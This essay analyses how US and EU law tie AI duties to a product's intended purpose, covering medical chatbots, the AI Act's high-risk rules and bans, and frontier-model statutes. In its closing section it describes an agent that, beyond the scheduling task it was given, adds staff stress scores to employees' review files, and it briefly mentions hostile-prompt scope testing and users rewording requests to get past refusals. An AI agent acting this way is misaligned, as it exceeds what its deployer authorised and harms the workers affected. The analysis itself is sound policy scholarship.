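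OpenAI built a feature for connecting medical records to ChatGPT Health, and in the same month Anthropic began letting some US subscribers connect their health records to Claude. These features are better evidence of a health-related purpose than a model's general ability to answer medical questions, because a company with no interest in health would have little reason to build them. But they don't settle whether that purpose includes diagnosis. OpenAI disclaims diagnosis, and people have many other reasons to consult their records, such as preparing for an appointment.

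Whether the FDA treats a product as a medical device depends largely on what the product does with the records. In a 2024 paper, the FDA said that software is a device, and a focus of its oversight, if it analyses a particular patient's information and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Explaining what a potassium test measures is different from telling a user that his result means kidney disease, even though the same disclaimer appears at the bottom of the screen in both cases.

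The FDA has so far responded to consumer chatbots mainly with general guidance and requests for comment. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that these tools were multiplying while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. At least one product may be an exception. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that uses a language model to hold the conversation but a fixed protocol to make the decisions.

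This gives companies an awkward incentive to claim less about their products. A firm that claims its software can diagnose one disease has to prove it to the FDA, but a firm that makes weaker claims may avoid review even if its chatbot will discuss any disease. The states suing OpenAI over dangerous medical advice have avoided the question of intended use by relying on consumer protection law.

### The FDA's 2024 paper on uncertain limits

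The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (November 2024), a briefing paper for the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, says that foundation models are usually not intended as medical devices. These are general-purpose models that other firms build products on. A product built on one may be a device if its maker gives it a medical purpose. That maker remains responsible for the product's safety, even though it may know little about how the developer trained the model and have little control over later changes to it.

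The briefing paper's main example is an app that tells users whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. A conventional version looks up the pair and summarises the published reports, and the FDA generally would not enforce the device rules against it. A generative version with the same stated purpose might also recommend a different combination as a treatment. Similarly, a tool for summarising a doctor's appointment might add a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned.

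The FDA concluded that such outputs make it hard to establish "the bounds of a device's intended use". This seems to mix two problems. An invented diagnosis is a malfunction, so it is poor evidence of what anyone intended. If the app regularly makes a recommendation because its maker left the model free to do so, that is closer to a design choice. The briefing paper partly addresses this difference with the question of whether the maker has "sufficiently controlled" the product.

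A year later the committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot as a standalone treatment for major depression. Experts worried that it could miss symptoms and that people would use it for more than its intended purpose, which Mondaq reports they called "scope creep". A prescription would control only who received the chatbot, and the patient could then discuss anything with it unsupervised.

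### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a longer set of proposals and questions, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its web page for the document, the agency stresses that the document is not guidance, even in draft, and takes no position on whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The discussion paper would rank each function of a device by how far it directs or takes action, and by how much harm relying on a wrong answer could cause. According to Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, although both functions only provide information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision would rank below software that starts stroke treatment without supervision.

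The FDA would not consider an instruction less directive because it came with a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor." Reviewers would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can move from general information to telling the user what to do. Advice to patients may rank as riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients can't check it.

But the ranking applies only to products that are already devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, the question that matters most to a company with a general chatbot. Industry wants to keep the current device boundary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part ranking but asks the FDA not to use the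 word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA suggests testing products that are medical devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency's view that it may be unreasonable to test "every conceivable input", just as no medical school tests a student on every possible case. Standard tests would first measure the device's safety, knowledge and reliability. The device would then have to perform well on clinical cases in increasingly realistic settings. The tests would cover the finished product as patients or doctors use it, not the underlying model alone.

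One of the ten proposed tests checks whether a device stays within its scope. Testers would try to draw it outside that scope with hostile prompts, emotional appeals like the intern's plea, and long conversations. The device would also fail if it refused too much. This is a better test of a purpose limit than the one Weissman and colleagues used, because a model can't pass it by withholding urgent help. But it can check only topics and actions, such as whether a skin-cancer tool starts giving advice about insulin, and not whether the person asking is a doctor, a patient or a novelist.

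The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, though it sells regulatory services to companies that would benefit. Apart from cost, a good argument for the approach is that a sample of real conversations can show what people use an open-ended product for, which no test before release can do. The weakness is that some failures would reach patients before monitoring detected them.

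### Starting from the purpose or from the capability

European device law has a similar difficulty later, in its rules on managing risk. A manufacturer states its device's intended purpose, identifies the hazards of using it for that purpose and of foreseeable misuse, reduces those hazards, and then monitors the device in use. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) called this process "forward-walking" and argued that it works badly for language models, even those specialised for medicine.

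They imagine a model that helps family doctors to spot lung cancer. A doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's notes and asks questions. The manufacturer intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and not for emergencies or for decisions about follow-up treatment. The argument then has three parts:

1. **Use.** One doctor asks the model to look for cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers both, so in practice its use has spread from lung cancer to lung disease in general.
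2. **Risk.** The model sometimes invents symptoms that are not in the notes. The manufacturer can't easily estimate how often this will cause harm, because that depends on the question and the disease. Further training may remove some errors while leaving others or adding new ones.
3. **Monitoring.** New uses and new kinds of error keep appearing after the sale, and the manufacturer must decide whether each one still fits the purpose it originally assessed.

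Onitiu and colleagues propose that the manufacturer also work backwards from what the model can do, such as answer questions about X-rays, to who might use that ability and for what. The manufacturer would then test which questions the model can safely answer and how users should phrase them, and decide which remaining risks are acceptable for which tasks. Only then would it define the model's intended purpose. They present this as an addition to the existing process.

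The first part of the argument is too quick to infer a device's intended purpose from how it is used. Under EU law, the manufacturer's materials define that purpose, so a doctor who asks about an abscess is using the device off-label, not giving it a new intended purpose. The third part relies partly on the claim that a model learns from new cases after release. A model with fixed weights does not learn in that sense, although its answers change with what users type. The argument is still right that, in practice, a manufacturer that considers only cancer will miss hazards that any tester would find by asking about an abscess.

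Other legal scholars have replied that medicine has long dealt with this gap. Doctors use drugs and devices off-label, and companies find new purposes for old products, so regulators already have experience with products that can do more than their makers intend. The scholars accept that language models widen the gap, but they doubt that anyone could list the foreseeable uses of such a flexible product, and warn that trying could make the rules unworkable. They would leave more of the monitoring to hospitals and other health systems, which can observe how doctors use a model.

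That reply is persuasive for the lung-cancer tool, because a hospital has records, specialists and a duty to its patients. It is much less persuasive when someone uses a chatbot at home, where there is no health system to do the monitoring. For that user, reasoning backwards from capability may be the only check before the advice arrives, and only the company that supplies the chatbot can carry it out.

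### Output as evidence of intent

If a chatbot regularly gives diagnoses, a regulator might argue that its maker must intend it to. The US rule gives this argument some support, because it counts a product's design as evidence of intent. The maker chose the training data, can test the answers and could train the model to give fewer diagnoses. It is also harder to disguise a chatbot's use in its answers than in its marketing, since the answers are what patients receive.

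A capable general-purpose model will give diagnostic answers whether or not anyone wanted a medical product. As with a customer's stated purpose, these answers are evidence of intent only to the extent that they are more likely if the maker intends diagnosis than if it doesn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that models built for diagnosis name a likely illness in 95% of conversations about symptoms, and general models with no medical aim do so in 80%. One such answer then multiplies the odds that the maker intends diagnosis by only about 1.2. Now suppose 60% of makers that intend diagnosis let users import laboratory results, but only 5% of other makers do. Finding that feature multiplies the odds by 12.

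The Weissman experiment gives even weaker evidence of intent, because the researchers themselves told the models that they were clinical decision-support tools. If a software firm had written those instructions for a product it sold to doctors, they would be good evidence of that firm's intent, but they are not evidence of what OpenAI or Meta intended when they released the models.

A chatbot's output is better evidence of its intended purpose when the maker has responded to that output. A company might find that its wellness chatbot diagnoses users in four out of ten conversations about symptoms, have a cheap way to reduce this, and decide against it because users like the diagnoses. An internal record of that decision would be much stronger evidence than the answers themselves. A company that advertised its chatbot with users' stories of successful diagnoses would go further, adopting the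 output as its own claim. The case is less clear if the maker has made no such decision and the chatbot tells a user it can diagnose his rash. A regulator could treat that as a statement by the company, while the company could call it an error.

Treating output alone as proof would also give makers a reason to suppress any answer that sounded like a diagnosis, including advice to give naloxone, and less reason to measure what their models tell patients. Output should therefore count as supporting evidence, with more weight when the maker knew about it and chose to keep it.

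Regulators could instead base some duties on what a product does, whatever its maker intended. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA might authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to particular diseases, or assess the firm instead of each product. They concede that nobody yet knows how best to test the safety and effectiveness of a product with such a broad use. A narrower duty would be easier to carry out. A company whose chatbot regularly gives medical advice could be required to test how well the chatbot recognises emergencies and to report serious injuries. These requirements could apply without the company admitting, or a regulator proving, that the chatbot is for diagnosis.

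## How AI laws divide duties between developer and deployer

The EU's AI Act, like European device law, starts from the purpose a supplier states for its product. It also covers customers who give a product a new purpose, and sometimes makes them, instead of the supplier, responsible for its safety.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. In the stress example, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the product built on it, and the call centre, airline and clinic are deployers. But CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

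### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines two kinds of use. The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

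The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both its intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. A provider can narrow the intended purpose by rewriting its documents, but this doesn't make misuse any less foreseeable. For example, a firm that sells software for checking pilots can predict that some manager will use the scores in an appraisal, so it might delete each score after the flight.

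Under the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may be on a list that covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The list includes ranking job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and have it assessed before sale.

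The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It also changed the test for a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent risks to health and safety or, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people or property.

### When a customer changes the purpose

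Suppose a recruiter uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider by supplying documentation, explaining known limitations and giving technical access for testing. It owes none of this help if it "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

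It is unclear when a customer has modified a system's intended purpose. The provider's documents define that purpose, and the recruiter has not changed them, so ranking applicants might be only a foreseeable misuse. Practising lawyers tend to read the article more broadly. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, even if it develops nothing.

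In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, a lawyer named Scannell calls Article 25 a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids customers to screen CVs with its Copilot assistant, and a customer's employee does it anyway. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether one employee's decision is enough to make the company a provider.

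### Whether a line in the terms is enough

A developer of a general-purpose assistant could try to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says this is not enough if the developer's examples, presentation or product positioning promote those uses. Any limit must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the developer's materials.

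The draft goes further if a developer presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. It would then treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. The intended purpose of a system offered "for anything" would therefore include ranking job applicants. Under US device law, by contrast, a product without a medical purpose is not a device just because some doctors use it.

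The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many developers advertise general-purpose products for recruitment and public-sector decisions, so the draft may hold these developers to a demanding standard.

| How the developer sells its assistant | Who has the provider's duties if a recruiter ranks applicants with it |
|---|---|
| For any office task, with no exclusions | The developer |
| With an exclusion in the terms, but advertisements aimed at recruiters | The developer |
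| With the same clear exclusion everywhere | The recruiter, on the broad reading of Article 25 |

In the last case, the recruiter must document a product whose developer may refuse to supply any documents. If the developer instead supplies only a model and a software firm builds the ranking product, Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

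The draft isn't binding, and a court might reject its approach to broad products, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, not everything the system can do. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

A safeguard that makes the assistant decline to rank applicants could support an exclusion in the developer's terms, as evidence that the developer meant it. But the draft's list covers documents and marketing, so a refusal would not make up for an advertisement aimed at recruiters.

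### The three stress scores under the workplace ban

Except for medical or safety reasons, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans placing an AI system on the market to infer people's emotions at work or in education, putting one into service "for this specific purpose", and using one in that way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when all its conditions hold at once.

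The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists systems that infer emotions from written text as outside the ban. The call centre could therefore transcribe its agents' calls, have a model rate the stress in the wording, and use the ratings in the same appraisals. The system would probably still be high-risk, because the law lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use. A model could enforce this part of the rule because it can easily tell audio from text, but this part protects the agents least.

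Liability under the ban differs between the three customers and their suppliers.

| Use | Deployer | Software firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisals at the call centre | Liable | Liable if it supplied the product for scoring staff | Not liable merely for supplying the model |
| Safety checks at the airline | Not liable unless it reuses stress scores for something else | Not liable if it supplied the product for safety | Not liable |
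| Diagnosis at the clinic | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The hardest case arises when a software firm sells its product for scoring customers' voices, but the call centre uses it to appraise its agents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission expects the firm to exclude banned uses in its terms, explain them in its instructions, build in safeguards and act on any misuse it learns of, but not to monitor customers' activities generally. A firm that did all this would have a good defence, but not if it kept serving the call centre after reading about the appraisals.

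The ban applies less directly to the model developer because it covers AI systems, and a model alone is only a component of a system. But if the call centre uploads its recordings to the developer's own chatbot, the same expectations apply to the developer as the provider of a complete system.

When the airline's manager opens a pilot's stress score on Friday, the airline is responsible, because the software firm still supplied the product for safety. The airline might argue that reading an old score isn't "using" an AI system. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the Act doesn't define "use", but the Commission reads the word broadly, which makes that defence weak.

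The airline and clinic still have other duties even though their uses fall outside the ban. Permitted emotion recognition is on the high-risk list, so from December 2027 the software firm will need to meet a provider's duties if it sells the airline a stress product. Since August 2026, deployers have also had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. If the software firm sells its product for diagnosing depression, medical device law applies as well. The clinic may become the provider if it instead adapts a general assistant for diagnosis.

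The maximum fine for most breaches of operators' duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which is less than half the maximum for a banned practice. But about a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

### Why the nudification ban suits a model better

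The ban on nudification apps sets different tests for suppliers and users. A supplier breaks it if the system is intended to make the forbidden images, or if the system foreseeably makes them without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A designer who edits holiday photographs with an app that lacks safeguards is not liable if the app accidentally produces a nude image. The app's supplier may be liable even if it never intended the app to produce nude images.

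Model-level safeguards count towards the supplier's defence. The regulation's introductory text lists refusal training, data cleaning and content filters as possible measures. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Safeguards that sometimes fail can therefore still help a supplier comply.

A developer can also measure how well such a safeguard works. Testers could make 10,000 attempts to get a nude image of a real person and count the successes. If none succeeded, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar attempts would succeed. No equivalent test exists for the workplace ban, because a tester who receives a stress score of 71 can't tell from the score whether the model has failed.

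Refusing turns away fewer lawful users here than it would with stress scores, because the ban covers only realistic intimate images of identifiable people. It doesn't cover cartoonish bodies, people nobody could identify, or edits that reveal nothing more, such as a new background. A model could refuse every realistic nude of an identifiable person and still serve most artists. It would still turn away some lawful users, including adults who consent to images of themselves and doctors who need anatomical simulations.

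Under the regulation, services intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured. This handles consent outside the model, much like the account checks for security testers, except that the permission needed is that of the person in the picture.

The limit of "significant technical modification" matters for open-weight models. A user who gets round a refusal by rewording a request has not modified the model, so the supplier should anticipate such rewording. Retraining the model to remove its refusals is probably a significant modification. The regulation also requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the supplier released the system, since a developer can't update copies on other people's computers.

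Another reason the supplier's safeguards matter more here than in the workplace is that the Act doesn't count people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity as deployers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act keeps this exemption. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore probably doesn't break the Act, although he may break national criminal law. Only the supplier has duties under the Act in that case, whereas at the call centre there is always an employer to hold responsible.

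### Duties that apply whatever the use

Other laws give developers duties that don't depend on how each customer uses the model. The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it defines as risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, including those to fundamental rights and safety and a possible loss of control over the model.

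California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on a smaller set of disasters. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the two states' requirements.

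| | EU systemic-risk rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of the most capable models, with a presumption above 10^25 training operations | Developers with models above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
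| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework |
| Time to report a serious incident | No undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

A developer can carry out these duties without knowing why a call centre wants stress scores. It has to consider what people in general might do with the model, which it can study by testing it and examining misuse reports. But the duties do little to protect the call centre's agents. An unfair appraisal is not a catastrophe under SB 53. It is also not a systemic risk under EU law, because a much smaller model could produce the same score.

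Wang and colleagues describe rules for general-purpose models as broad but shallow. Children's stories, legal documents and computer code raise different concerns, so a rule that covers all three has to leave out most of what matters in each. This is a good reason not to rely on such rules for employment or medicine. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the danger comes from the capability itself and a rule for each profession would come too late.

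The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An obvious example would be an agent that attacked an outside company while carrying out a harmless task. The call centre's appraisals would be a poor fit, because the model returns the score that the customer asked for. The draft would therefore cover cases where nobody chose a forbidden purpose, and leave cases where a customer chose one to other laws.

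### The case for placing purpose duties on deployers

The argument for giving deployers the duties that depend on purpose runs as follows:

1. Such a duty applies because of a fact about the use.
2. The deployer chooses the use, so it already knows that fact, while the developer may have no way to learn it.
3. A duty works best when it falls on someone who can tell whether it applies and can change what happens.
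4. Deployers should therefore bear these duties, and developers should answer for things they control, such as the model's capabilities, their marketing and their response to misuse they discover.

This works well for the workplace ban. The call centre knows that it is writing appraisals, and it can comply by leaving the scores out, which requires no technical knowledge of the model.

For many high-risk duties, though, the deployer needs to know more than the purpose. The recruiter knows that it is ranking applicants, but it also has to find out whether the model ranks them fairly, and a firm with ten employees can't inspect the training data or run a large evaluation. It is reasonable to say that a firm shouldn't buy a hiring tool it can't assess. It is less reasonable to apply that standard to a company that becomes a provider because one employee pasted some CVs into an assistant.

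A better approach is to assign each duty to the party that can find the relevant facts most cheaply. Suppose 2,000 recruiters use the same model, and testing its error rates would cost each of them €20,000, or €40 million in total. The developer could run the same tests once for perhaps €1 million and share the results. But to learn what the recruiters use the model for, the developer would have to investigate 2,000 firms that each already know their own use. The developer should therefore supply the facts about the model that are the same for everyone, and each deployer should answer for its own purpose.

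A model that does well in the developer's tests may do badly on one recruiter's applicants, so under this division the recruiter would still have to check some results itself. That is far less work than evaluating the model from scratch. The exemption in Article 25 undermines the division because it lets a developer that clearly excludes high-risk uses keep its test results from the recruiter. Lawmakers could let developers exclude a use but still require them to disclose known limitations.

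Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that the AI Act tacitly assumes that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clear role. Agents make all three assumptions less likely to hold, and they widen the gap between what developers and deployers know. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends on their intended use.

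Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it had the same purpose, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote about two offices, but it illustrates how an agent's activities can depart from the task its deployer declared.

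Suppose the call centre has an agent that arranges shifts and can open its files. A manager asks the agent to "get everything ready for Thursday's reviews". The agent finds stress scores that the call centre collected for staff training and adds them to each employee's file. The software firm sold the call centre a scheduling tool, and the manager never mentioned stress, so it is hard to say who modified the intended purpose, or when.

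The objection is strongest against duties that somebody must carry out before a use begins. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed before supplying it or putting it into service, so a purpose that emerges mid-task comes too late for that assessment. A ban on a use applies whenever the use occurs, even if nobody declared a purpose beforehand. The employer can still be liable for the appraisals, and it decides which files the agent may open.

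The agent's supplier could help by making the agent stop and ask before it moves data from one part of a business to another. A model can follow that instruction because it can see both folders. The manager would then have to approve adding stress scores to the personnel files, and the log would record who had decided what the scores were for.
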